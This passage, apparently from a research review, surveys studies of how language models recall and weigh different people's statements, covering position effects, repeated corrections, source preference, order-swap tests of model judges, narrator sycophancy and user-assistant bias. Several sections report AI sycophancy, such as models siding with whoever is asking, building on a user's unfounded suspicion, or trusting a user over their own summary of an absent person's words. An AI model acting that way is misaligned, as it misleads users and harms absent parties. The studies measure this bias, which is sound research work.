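The recency effect here is easy to explain, since running span gives a model more practice with late items. Primacy is harder to explain because free recall requires every item equally. Salvatore and colleagues traced it to reading from left to right. A recurrent network, an older design that also processes words in order, showed strong primacy, while T5, whose encoder reads the input in both directions, showed none. They also found that attention sinks played a role. These are initial tokens that receive a large share of the attention despite carrying little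 meaning. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the primacy effect and worsened recall of the whole list, but had no significant effect on running span.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) offers a rival account, deriving the U shape mathematically from the architecture, before any training. It also reports that the dip became deeper relative to the end during the first 100 steps of training. Both accounts attribute primacy partly to the architecture, but they differ on how much depends on training. The near-perfect free recall in Salvatore and colleagues' models strongly favours their account, because it suggests that the right training can overcome whatever bias a model starts with, at least for 64 nouns. Developers might therefore be able to remove the dip without a new architecture.

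In trained models, the influence of the first and last words in a passage varies by layer. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) estimated how much each position in a ten-word window contributed to predicting the next word. The researchers slid the window along the text so that every word occupied every position. In the early layers, the last two positions accounted for about 30% to 40% of the total, and their share rose steadily with depth. Primacy, the extra influence of the first positions, was weaker and peaked in the early layers. The pattern barely changed when the researchers scrambled the words, so it doesn't depend on what the text means.

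That study tested four fairly old models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, on predicting the next word, which is a different task from recalling a fact. In the final layer, nearly all the importance necessarily fell on the word just before the prediction.

The wording around a fact can also change how much its position matters. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's small Gemma 4-e4b model two short texts that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. Neither answer is right, so the results show a preference rather than an error of recall. The model leaned towards the text it read first in all ten ways of presenting the disagreement. Moving a recommendation from second place to first multiplied the odds of the model choosing it by about 1.4 with one wording and almost 6 with another. The study used only 13 pairs of words, but its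 results are a good reason to distrust any single figure for a model's primacy effect.

### Short stories in which models do better than people

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, found hardly any difficulty in a setting closer to ordinary reading. They wrote stories of a few sentences in which someone tidies a room and moves objects between places such as a box, a bag and a drawer, and asked where one of the objects ended up. The stories had five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

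Forty-eight people read stories from the first four levels, with 40 seconds for each. Their accuracy fell from 87% at the first level to 65% at the fourth when they had to write the answer, and from 89% to 76% when they chose between options. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect at all five levels. Smaller models did worse on the harder stories, but even a model with 410 million parameters reached human-level accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to a right and a wrong continuation.

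The stories also differed in how recently the object in question had appeared. This had no significant effect on people's performance after controlling for complexity. Drożdż and Heilbron report that test only for people, but the two largest models made so few errors that order can't have affected their performance much either.

These results may differ from those of the box experiments, in which Llama-3.1-70B often failed to name a box's contents when given no worked examples, because the questions differ. Drożdż and Heilbron ask about one object, so the model can follow that object through the story. The box experiments ask for everything in a box after as many as twelve changes. "When can Ben move?" resembles the story question, while "What has to be ready by moving day?" is more like the box question because the answer may draw on what several people said at different times.

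### When order matters

Length is probably the most important condition. Without filler, the models that Veseli and colleagues tested answered most of the direct questions with at least 95% accuracy. When irrelevant text surrounded the same facts, they became harder to find, and their position began to matter.

The number of people matters too, since position identifies an entry less precisely in the middle of a long list. But a person's place in the reasoning may matter more than their place in the text. In *NeedleChain* (2025), each input contains many statements, each about a different named person, and the model needs all of them to reach the answer. The researchers checked which names the model left out of its response. The model omitted people in the middle of the chain of reasoning much more often than others, while a statement's place in the text made little difference.

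An office plan can have chains like this. Ana's team can't choose its desks until Ben's cabinet has a place, and Ben's cabinet has to wait until Chloe has her step-free route. Ben's request is the middle link, so if the pattern carries over, the model would be most likely to drop it, even if it was the last message in the chat.

A difference in cues may explain why GPT-4.1 could find one sentence in a million tokens while later models missed a maths problem in 8,000. A question about a specific fact gives the model words to search with, while an instruction to carry out whatever task appears in the text gives it much less to search with. This is a guess, as the two tests differ in many other ways, but it fits the evidence that models gather facts about a person when something prompts them to.

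The order of the nine requirements in the office chat should hardly matter if Ana asks a current model directly what Ben needs. Order is more likely to matter if the assistant has months of messages to read, serves 30 people and receives an instruction that names none of them.

### Repetition as a reminder

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* tested whether repeating a request helps by adding a second copy of the maths problem. With both copies in the middle, accuracy rose from 40% to 92% for Kimi k2.5 and from 22% to 70% for MiMo-v2-Flash, but stayed at 4% for the Qwen model. With the second copy at the end, all nine models scored within four percentage points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. In inputs of 64,000 tokens, a second copy at the end fully corrected the dip in accuracy for two of the four models that had a measurable one, but left the other two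 10 and 12 points short. One reminder from Ben just before the assistant writes the plan is therefore likely to help him more than a second message in the middle.

Repetition can also help a statement prevail over what a model learned in training, though the benefit probably levels off after the first few mentions. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes prompts that named a different capital from the one the model had memorised. With two copies of the statement, every model in the Pythia family followed the prompt 85% to 97% of the time. Four or eight copies added little. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports a similar plateau, in which the model's answer probabilities stop changing as a claim is repeated more often.

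Models can also respond to a mention of something in the same way whether the text affirms or denies it. In another test in *Memory vs. Context?*, the statement denied that the city was the capital. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters responded almost as if the statement had asserted it. In the 12-billion version, the denial lowered the probability of that answer by 42 percentage points, and it had less effect when other text separated it from the question. When Ben writes "10 March no longer works for me", a weak model might treat the repeated mention of 10 March as further support for the old date. Large assistants should be much less prone to this, because the problem shrank quickly as model size increased.

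### Repetition against a correction

Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories get in the way of newer ones. Someone with a new phone number, for example, may keep reciting the old one. Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for this in *Unable to Forget*. The input assigns a value to each of 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", and then repeatedly replaces those values, with updates to different categories mixed together. The model must then give the latest value for every category.

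Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values per category, $N$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a - b \log N$$

Each doubling of $N$ therefore lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, whether from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same category. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept the total length constant, so text length alone does not explain the drop. Labelling the earlier values as outdated barely improved accuracy.

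Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models inputs containing a series of values for each category, then asked for either the first or the latest value in each. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model did better overall on first values. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable memory tests, because new information tends to displace old.

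The gap between scores for first and latest values varied widely between models. Out of a perfect score of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 and 170. A model can therefore recall the latest values nearly as well as the first, although few did in this test.

Evidence is mixed on whether using a larger model would help. Wang and Sun found that larger models withstood interference better, and that size explained about 26% of the variation between models. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 6%, which was not statistically significant. They suggest their figure is lower because their sample contained more models that use only part of the network for each token, and total parameter count overstates the effective size of such models.

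*Learning to Forget* (2026) points to a likely cause: attention has no specific means of suppressing tokens that are out of date. A crude calculation shows how this could help a party at one time and hurt it at another. Suppose that each old mention of a date attracts one unit of attention and the newest mention attracts $r$ units. If the text mentions the date $N$ times, the newest mention receives the share

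$$\frac{r}{r + N - 1}$$

Let $r$ be 5. Ben gave 10 March once and then corrected it to 20 March, so $N$ is 2 and the new date gets 5/6 of the attention, or 83%. Ana stated her deadline of 16 March in four messages. If she then moves it to 23 March, $N$ is 5 and the new deadline gets 5/9, or 56%. Her repetition did no harm while every mention gave the same date, but after the change her four old messages compete with her one correction. Real models have many attention heads and don't simply add up mentions, so these percentages are only useful for showing the direction of the effect.

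By this reasoning, someone who has pressed a point often and then changes their mind is most at risk. Ben's single correction is a mild case, since models still averaged about 94% when each category had three values, even though the tests asked for all 46 categories at once. Dozens of updates to the same item are unusual in an office chat but could easily occur in a long price negotiation or a project whose dates change every week.

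### One person twice or two people once

When two people disagree, repetition can also affect whose version the model adopts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two tables, each with a named source, that disagreed about an invented person, building or product. There is no right answer about invented facts, but the design separates the number of sources from the number of times a claim appears, which usually go together.

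Most models preferred the table from a government agency to the one from a social media user. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how much the models' preference changed.

| Change on the social media side | Average shift in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The same user's table appears twice | 30 |
| Two users each have a copy of the table | 34 |
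| One table names both users as its source | 6 |

Both kinds of repetition reversed the preference for the government, but adding a second user to the same table did not. The models responded mainly to the amount of text, and the number of people behind it had little effect. In the office, two messages from Ana might carry nearly as much weight as one each from Ana and Chloe, while a joint message from Ben and Chloe might count for little more than a message from Ben alone. Repetition may have this effect even when the wording varies. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which several paraphrases of one argument outweighed support from distinct arguments, which is worrying for minority opinions in a consultation.

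When a model chooses between two conflicting statements, the person whose statement it leaves out may not find out. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes tests with two contradictory statements in a text of about 1,000 or 25,000 words. In the shorter texts, almost every answer gave one version and left out the other. The prompt asked for only a name, which discourages any mention of a conflict. Without that instruction, the answers mentioned more of the contradictions but still missed a large majority. If Ana's and Ben's dates conflict, an assistant that behaves like this would report one of them as settled.

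### Familiar names

There is less evidence on prominence. Few experiments vary a party's prominence, keep the facts the same, and check the model's answers against a correct answer.

The best of these tests concerns familiarity. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then replaced the people, places, companies, dates and numbers with invented ones, but kept the structure of the text and the reasoning each question required. All nine models did worse on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, dropped only from 95.7% to 92.3%, but that means it made 78% more errors. The largest drop was 15.7 points, for one small model on one type of question.

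Only 1% to 3% of wrong answers to the reasoning questions gave the answer from the real article. More reasoning didn't close the gap in GPT-OSS-20B, the model Tighidet and colleagues used to test this. The size of the effect of names alone is uncertain, because the numbers and dates changed as well. On reasoning questions with the same answer in both versions, only three of the nine models did significantly worse with the invented text. A more consistent drop would be expected if unfamiliar names were the main problem.

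An older experiment suggests the opposite. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could recall a sentence from a long text. The model scored 68.2% when the sentence recommended something to do in San Francisco and 93.7% when it was about an invented place, Thornfield Hollow. The proposed explanation is that the model had learned a lot about San Francisco that differed from the sentence.

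The two findings are compatible if familiarity helps when a text agrees with what the model has learned and hurts when it doesn't. Tighidet and colleagues have some evidence for this. As they replaced more of the names and numbers with invented ones, accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered. The mixed texts, which made false statements about real things, were the hardest.

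Ana, Ben and Chloe are equally unknown to the model, so none should benefit from prominence. The removal firm might benefit if it is a national chain. A model may handle routine facts about a famous firm slightly better than those about a local one, but it may also be more likely to overlook the chain's unusual terms, such as having no crew on Sundays. The effect may vanish in short texts. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the everyday objects in their stories with nonsense words or absurd items, including a volcano and happiness, and accuracy stayed within three percentage points.

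### Status, detail and wording

The experiments on stated status measure which conflicting claims a model prefers, so they are better evidence of how models weigh claims than of how well they recall them. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested ranked government agencies and newspapers above individuals. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. A source's academic title, gender and age had only weak effects. These weak effects are mildly reassuring for a chat among colleagues, although none of the sources had authority over the decision, as an office manager might.

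In Fitch's cleanest comparison of source and position, the way a text presented its source mattered far more than where it appeared in the prompt. One text was presented as coming from an official guideline and the other from a recent team update. The role attached to a recommendation changed its odds about eightfold, in favour of the update, while its position changed them by a factor of about 1.7. Ben might therefore benefit from clearly labelling his new date as a correction. However, the model was small and the prompts were short. The heading and the sentence below it also changed together, so it is unclear which had the effect.

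There is more direct evidence that the amount of detail matters. *Hidden in the Haystack* (2025) reports that models have more trouble finding a short relevant passage than a longer one. By that measure, a model would be more likely to miss Ben's "cabinet pls" than Chloe's paragraph about her interviews. However, the relevant passages were not people's requests, and a longer request usually contains more information as well as more words.

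These tests of recall provide almost no support for the conjecture that models favour assertive users, though it is still plausible. Fitch cites a 2024 study by Alexander Wan and co-authors in which models largely ignored an authoritative style, while in Fitch's own experiments models responded strongly to explicit labels. None of these experiments varies whether a person is the grammatical subject of a sentence, as in "Ben needs a cabinet" versus "a cabinet is needed for Ben".

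## Experiments that swap the parties

In most of the recall tests, wrong answers were easy to identify. But when Ana needs everyone out by 16 March and Ben can't move before the 20th, there may be no right answer, and an assistant could have good reasons to side with Ana. A swap test can show whether her place in the conversation also influenced the assistant. The experimenter runs the same case twice, switching the two people's places the second time. If the assistant sides with whoever writes first both times, the order determined its choice.

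Such a test measures the flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the outcome changes, and directional bias, which is a consistent lean towards one position, such as the first. A model that guesses will have a high flip rate but no directional bias.

### Court cases with the order reversed

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied how easily arguments sway a model acting as a judge. They chose 15 appeals that had split the real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, because they wanted cases on which experts disagree. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Another 20 configurations acted as judges, and most of these were the same model with more or less reasoning. Each judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, and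 named the winner.

Suttle and Lillis took the trials in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1 and reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The reversal changed nothing of legal significance, but the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. For the large commercial models acting as judges, the range was 11% to 18%.

Suttle and Lillis also give the share of rulings that went to whichever party came first. Together, the two figures show which way the reversals went. Each judge in this table ruled on 116 pairs.

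| Judge | Pairs in which the winner changed | First-placed party won both times | Second-placed party won both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 21 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 28 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 67 | 35 | 32 |

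GPT-5-nano changed its ruling most often when the order of the parties was swapped, but it hardly favoured either position. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed far fewer rulings, but nearly always in favour of the party it read second. DeepSeek-Reasoner tended to favour the party it read first. So neither speaking first nor speaking last helps a party with every model, and someone who doesn't know which model will decide can't plan around its bias.

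Suttle and Lillis report a significant lean in eight of the 20 configurations, three towards the first party and five towards the second. One of the three is a Gemini Pro model, but the first party won only 51% of the time in their figures for it, so by their own test the count should probably be seven. The test is also rather insensitive, because it includes all the pairs in which the ruling never changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't among the eight, although 18 of its 21 reversals favoured the second party, which would be very unlikely by chance. Some reversals are noise, since a model can rule differently when given the same prompt twice, and noise might explain all 13 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reversals.

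### When the better advocate wins

The main experiment held the case fixed and varied who argued it. Suttle and Lillis assigned the four advocates (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to sides at random, so a judge that was indifferent to advocacy should have let each of them win about half the time. They measured the departure from half for each pair of advocates:

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

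Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two advocates' wins against each other, and $n$ is the number of trials between them. A score of 0 means they won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won. Between the strongest and weakest advocates, the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, so the stronger one won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Across all pairs, the stronger one typically won 58% to 70% of the time.

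For many judges, the quality of the advocate mattered much more than the order of the parties. DeepSeek-Chat ruled for the stronger advocate 90% of the time and for the party placed first 53% of the time.

A low score can occur because the judge holds to its own view of the case or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. To separate these causes, Suttle and Lillis asked each judge for a ruling without any arguments and then, in a new prompt, gave it only an argument for the side it had ruled against.

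| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate | Changed its ruling when the order was reversed | Changed its ruling after an argument for the other side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro (version 3, then 3.1) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Gemini Pro and GPT-5-nano have similar scores in the first column, but one-sided arguments rarely persuaded Gemini Pro, while most of them persuaded GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano's low score in the contest evidently reflects confusion. A developer who chose a judge only for its low persuadability might get one whose verdicts are close to random.

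It is debatable whether favouring the better-argued side is a fault. Suttle and Lillis point out that a right to be heard means little if no argument can change the judge's mind. A good argument may also raise a point that the judge would have missed, and in cases this close it seems reasonable for that point to decide the outcome. But chance decided who argued which side here, so the advocates' skill had nothing to do with the merits. A party that loses 90% of the time because its opponent uses a better model has a fair complaint, even if each ruling is defensible on its own.

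The stronger advocates could have won because of what they argued or how they argued it. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed the best points, this should have narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never significantly. Suttle and Lillis also had two of the advocates argue against copies of themselves, giving the summary to only one copy. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with 51% to 68% of the rulings. So content has some effect, but most of the gap remains when both sides have the best points. This suggests that presentation matters a lot, although weak advocates may also make poor use of good material.

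Human opinion doesn't settle the question either. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100 of them, barely more than chance. Like the model judges, both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither put GPT-4o last, which the model judges consistently did. The models may be responding to qualities that the graduates didn't care about, possibly including the number of separate points in an argument. All four Qwen configurations favoured the advocate who made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer.

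An advocate's skill produces a salience effect, in the sense used for the office chat. Chloe's vivid paragraph about her interviews is better advocacy than Ben's "cabinet pls". If the two requests conflict, her paragraph may deserve more weight because it explains what she would lose. But Ben's brevity is weak evidence of how much he needs the cabinet, and an assistant can ask him, which a court usually leaves to lawyers.

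A party that speaks for itself doesn't always benefit. In Wu (2026), *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, 20 models played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant appealing for sympathy. The statement left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model, and made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave a harsher verdict in 14% of cases and a milder one in 8%. The average changes were small, at most 0.6 points on a 15-point severity scale. Wu's explanation is that emotional appeals can look like signs of guilt. Another possibility is that the statements contained admissions. In Wu's sample case, the defendant tells the jury that she reacted when her partner came at her with a bottle, which largely confirms that she held the knife.

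### The same quarrel told by the other person

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel usually gives the only account of it, so the model has no other information about the other person's interests. Researchers often study this with posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

The most direct swap is in Klem and Peters (2026), *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They used 1,000 quarrels in which the forum had judged the poster not at fault, each with a second version told by the other person. In one, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the second version the mother describes a "much-needed night" with colleagues. The model had to judge each narrator separately as either at fault or not at fault, and Klem and Peters counted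 how often it cleared both.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82% of pairs through the programming interface that developers use, but in 43% in DeepSeek's consumer app. ChatGPT-5.3 showed the opposite pattern, clearing both narrators 24 percentage points more often in its app than through the programming interface. Klem and Peters could not tell which features of the apps caused these differences. The same model may therefore treat the absent party quite differently depending on whether the other person uses the app or the programming interface.

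When a model clears both people, its verdict favours whoever is asking, but the 82% probably overstates how much being the narrator matters. Because only two answers were available, a model that thought neither person had behaved badly would have to clear both, and this would be consistent. The two versions also differ in wording. "Drinks at a sports bar" and "a much-needed night" describe the same evening but give the model different reasons to sympathise.

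Another approach is to remove the narrator from the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 2,939 posts from the same forum in several ways, and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and found that all preserved the conflict.

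| Rewrite | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different trivial detail | 7.5% |
| First person, without the forum's question and jargon | 21.3% |
| Third person, with the narrator as "the main person" | 27.3% |

When given the same text again, the models changed their verdicts about 8% of the time, so the small edits had no visible effect. The third-person version clearly moved verdicts away from blaming one person and towards blaming everyone or no one.

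Most of the 27.3% instability seems to come from the style of the text and the question that goes with it, and much less from who is speaking. The first-person rewrite (middle row) kept the narrator and removed only the forum conventions, and it changed 21.3% of verdicts. Moving to the third person added just six points.

How the model is asked matters even more. In a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the story, without asking for a verdict, and used another model to sort the free-form replies. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. About a fifth of the replies to the original posts gave no verdict. Users often write to chatbots this way, so they may get more lenient replies than the forced-choice tests suggest.

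When the rewrites had narrators insist they had done nothing wrong, the models blamed them slightly more often. A remark that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised the rate of blame by about four percentage points.

*Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) uses questions about other people that, unlike these quarrels, have right answers. When the user's belief contradicted the right answer, scores fell by 6.9 to 12.5 points in the eight models in its main comparison. The drop was larger than missing information could explain. In one case, a colleague hired a week earlier was deferential and keen to learn, but the user presented this as suspicious and the model built on the suspicion.

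This is closer to a tracking error than anything in the forum studies, because the model misjudges the other person. If Ana tells the assistant that Ben is stalling, it may become worse at working out what Ben needs, even when it can read his messages. Taking the user's side may also harm the absent person in another way. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, and those whose chatbot took their side became less willing to repair the relationship.

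### What the user's seat is worth

Part of the narrator's advantage may come from being the user, regardless of the story. Training might lead a model to give more credence to whatever appears in the user's messages.

Suttle and Lillis have some evidence of this from their one-sided trials. They presented the argument for the other side either in a new prompt or as a user's reply to the model's earlier ruling, which the model could see. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with longer reasoning changed its ruling in 11% of cases when the argument came in a new prompt and in 55% when it came as a reply. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the figures were 29% and 88%. The argument was the same, so the increase must come from the form of the exchange, in which a user objects to what the model has said. GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed its ruling less often when it could see it.

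Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, removed the arguments altogether. They wrote conversations in which the user and the assistant take turns assigning colours to objects or numbers to letters, and always disagree. The model then has to say, for example, what colour an object is. Each side provides the same amount of information and has the last word equally often, so neither length nor order can favour one of them. The score is

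$$\frac{N_{user} - N_{assistant}}{N_{user} + N_{assistant}}$$

where $N_{user}$ and $N_{assistant}$ count the answers that follow each side. It runs from −1, when the model always follows the assistant's earlier statements, to 1, when it always follows the user's.

Among the 52 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored highest, at nearly 0.8, which means they sided with the user almost nine times out of ten. Claude 4 and GPT-5 models showed little or no bias. Reasoning models from every developer were close to neutral, as were base models, which have had no training as assistants. This suggests that later training causes the bias, and Pan and colleagues confirmed this in two small open models, where training on human preferences raised the score and training on worked reasoning lowered it. In the version published in 2026, they report that models trained to be biased with these artificial conversations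 also show the bias in realistic debates.

Favouring the user is often useful, since users correct the model's mistakes. It becomes a problem when the assistant's earlier statements are the only record of what someone else said. Suppose the assistant has summarised Ben's messages, including his new date of 20 March, and the user, Ana, later writes that Ben is fine with the 14th. A model with a score of 0.8 would tend to believe Ana over its own summary, even though the summary was based on Ben's own words. Newer models seem much less prone to this, at least with colours and numbers. The test doesn't cover following an absent principal's instructions or keeping their secrets, which are also part of loyalty.

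### Sellers who answer first

Place can also mean the order in which parties reply. Suppose the firm's assistant asks three removal companies for quotes. One has an automated agent and replies within seconds, while the others take an hour.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay for one. To test for order effects, the researchers varied the positions of three identical businesses in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, but the small Qwen3-4B model picked the third business on the list 57% of the time in the restaurant market and 67% in the contractor market.

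The order in which offers arrived had a far larger effect. Every model chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some settings. Third offers almost never succeeded. Their highest success rate was 13%, with GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where first offers won 60% of the time. A business in this market would gain more from replying faster than from lowering its prices.

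Bansal and colleagues think the agents settled for the first acceptable offer, and in the most extreme settings they never waited to compare. The agents could instead have failed to keep track of the later offers, but the evidence favours the first explanation, which is simpler. An agent that has already paid has no use for a second offer, even if it could have tracked one. The search results also support this explanation, since most of the models treated the positions alike when they could see all three businesses at once.

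Stopping early saves time and does the customer no harm if the businesses really are identical, but it harms the customer if they differ. In both cases, the removal company that replies slowly loses the job. In a separate experiment, the benefit to customers fell as the search returned more businesses. Between 3 and 100 results, it fell by 4% for GPT-4o and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that early acceptance contributed, because a longer list makes it more likely that a poor match replies first.

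A market operator could separate the two explanations by collecting all the offers and then delivering them together in random order. If the advantage disappeared, the agents had been stopping early. If the first offer listed still had an advantage, the cause would be an ordinary order effect. The models in the study all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may wait for more offers, so the 60% to 100% figure may not apply to current systems.

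Going first can also be an ordinary bargaining advantage. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), models haggled over a camera. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid about $423 on average when the buyer named the first price, compared with $432 when the seller opened at $520. Gemini 1.0 Pro also paid less when the buyer opened, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more. The models are old and the differences are small. People are also drawn towards the first price named, and this can happen without either side losing track of anyone's interests.

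### From a flipped result to a failed step

Ordinary transcripts can't isolate the effect of a person's place in the conversation. The person who writes first in an office chat may also be the most senior or have the simplest requests, and any of these could explain why the model's plan suits them. Swapping places rules out the other explanations because the same people make the same requests in both runs. If the results differ by more than noise, the change in place caused the difference.

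This method works only if the swap changes nothing else. The court cases came close to meeting that condition, since the order of two written arguments carries no information. The order of messages in a chat often matters, however. Exchanging Ben's two messages about his date, for example, would make 10 March the current one, so the experimenter has to swap all of Ana's messages with all of Ben's and keep each person's messages in sequence. Swapping narrators is harder, because the account of events changes with the narrator.

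A clean swap still doesn't show which of the four steps went wrong. Suppose the plan includes Ben's cabinet when he writes first and omits it when he writes second. Any of three failures in the second run could explain the difference. The model may have failed to record the request as his, recorded it but not retrieved it, or retrieved it but given it too little weight. Updating can't be the cause, because Ben never changed this request.

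In some settings, one step is a more likely source of the effect than another. A model judge that reads two arguments in a short prompt and has to name one of the two parties has little opportunity to lose track of either. If the order of the arguments changes its verdict, the cause is more likely to be how it weighs them, though it may also use less of one argument than the other.

An experimenter can narrow down the cause further by adding a factual question to each run, such as "What storage does Ben need?". Veseli and colleagues paired questions similarly when they tested position in long texts. If the model answers correctly only when Ben writes first, the position of his request affects whether the model can find it at all. If the model answers correctly in both runs but still leaves the cabinet out of one plan, the failure is probably not in recording. It could still be in retrieval,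 since the question gives the model a cue that the planning instruction lacks.

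## Summaries of debates and public consultations

Summaries are the most direct measure available of how evenly a model tracks people in realistic use. A single summary can show who was left out, because readers can compare it with the transcript of what each person said. If the office assistant summarises the chat about the move, Ben can check whether the summary mentions his cabinet and his new date. The model also doesn't have to take a side, since it can report both that Ana needs everyone out by 16 March and that Ben can't move before the 20th. An instruction to summarise doesn't name anyone, so it doesn't give the model the cue that makes a direct question about Ben easy to answer.

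Summaries only partly isolate tracking. They are shorter than their sources, so the model has to select, and it may leave out a point that it had available but gave little weight.

Governments already rely on such summaries. US federal agencies increasingly use language models to process public comments on proposed rules, according to *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026).

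### Rebuilding each speaker from the summary

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates, which contain 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. The researchers used debates from 2005 and 2006 because they needed both the original multilingual transcripts and official English translations, which the Parliament later stopped publishing. Each model summarised both versions of every debate in four ways, producing 2,000 summaries in total.

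Ordinary scores compare a whole summary with its whole source. Cunningham and colleagues use an invented debate to show what this misses. In the debate, John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would be a waste, and Ringo would prefer pastries. ROUGE-2, a common score, counts the pairs of adjacent words that the summary shares with the source. BERTScore, another common score, compares the meanings of the words.

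| Summary of the doughnut debate | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate but reworded | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

On both ordinary scores, a summary that ignores Ringo beats an accurate one in different words. The last column corrects this by scoring each speaker separately:

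1. A model that wrote none of the summaries (Qwen3-30B) reads only the finished summary and lists the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that it attributes to one speaker.
2. BERTScore compares this reconstruction with the speaker's original speech.
3. After repeating this for every speech, the researchers average the scores.

If the summary never mentions Ringo, his speech cannot be reconstructed from it, and he scores zero. The score has two components, recall and precision. Recall measures how much of the speech is preserved, so it is low when the model leaves a speaker out. Precision measures how much of the reconstruction the speech supports, so it is low when the model attributes statements to a speaker that they did not make.

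The reconstructions seem reliable. Three expert annotators checked 30 of them and judged 96% of the extractions accurate. When four models reconstructed the same 147 speeches, their scores agreed fairly well (the lowest correlation was 0.74). The comparison with the original speech is cruder. In the doughnut example, the accurate paraphrase scores only 0.05 higher than the summary that leaves out Ringo. The method is therefore better suited to comparing averages over hundreds of speeches than to judging whether a summary represents one person fairly.

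### Speakers in the middle of the debate

When the models summarised a whole debate in one step, the two Claude models represented early speakers best. Gemma 3 and Phi-4, both small open models, favoured late speakers and completely left out many of those in the middle. In the plots, speaking order made little difference for GPT-5.

To measure the effect, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to the fidelity score $\mu$ of a speech at relative position $x$, which runs from 0 for the start of the debate to 1 for the end:

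$$\text{logit}(\mu) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 x^2$$

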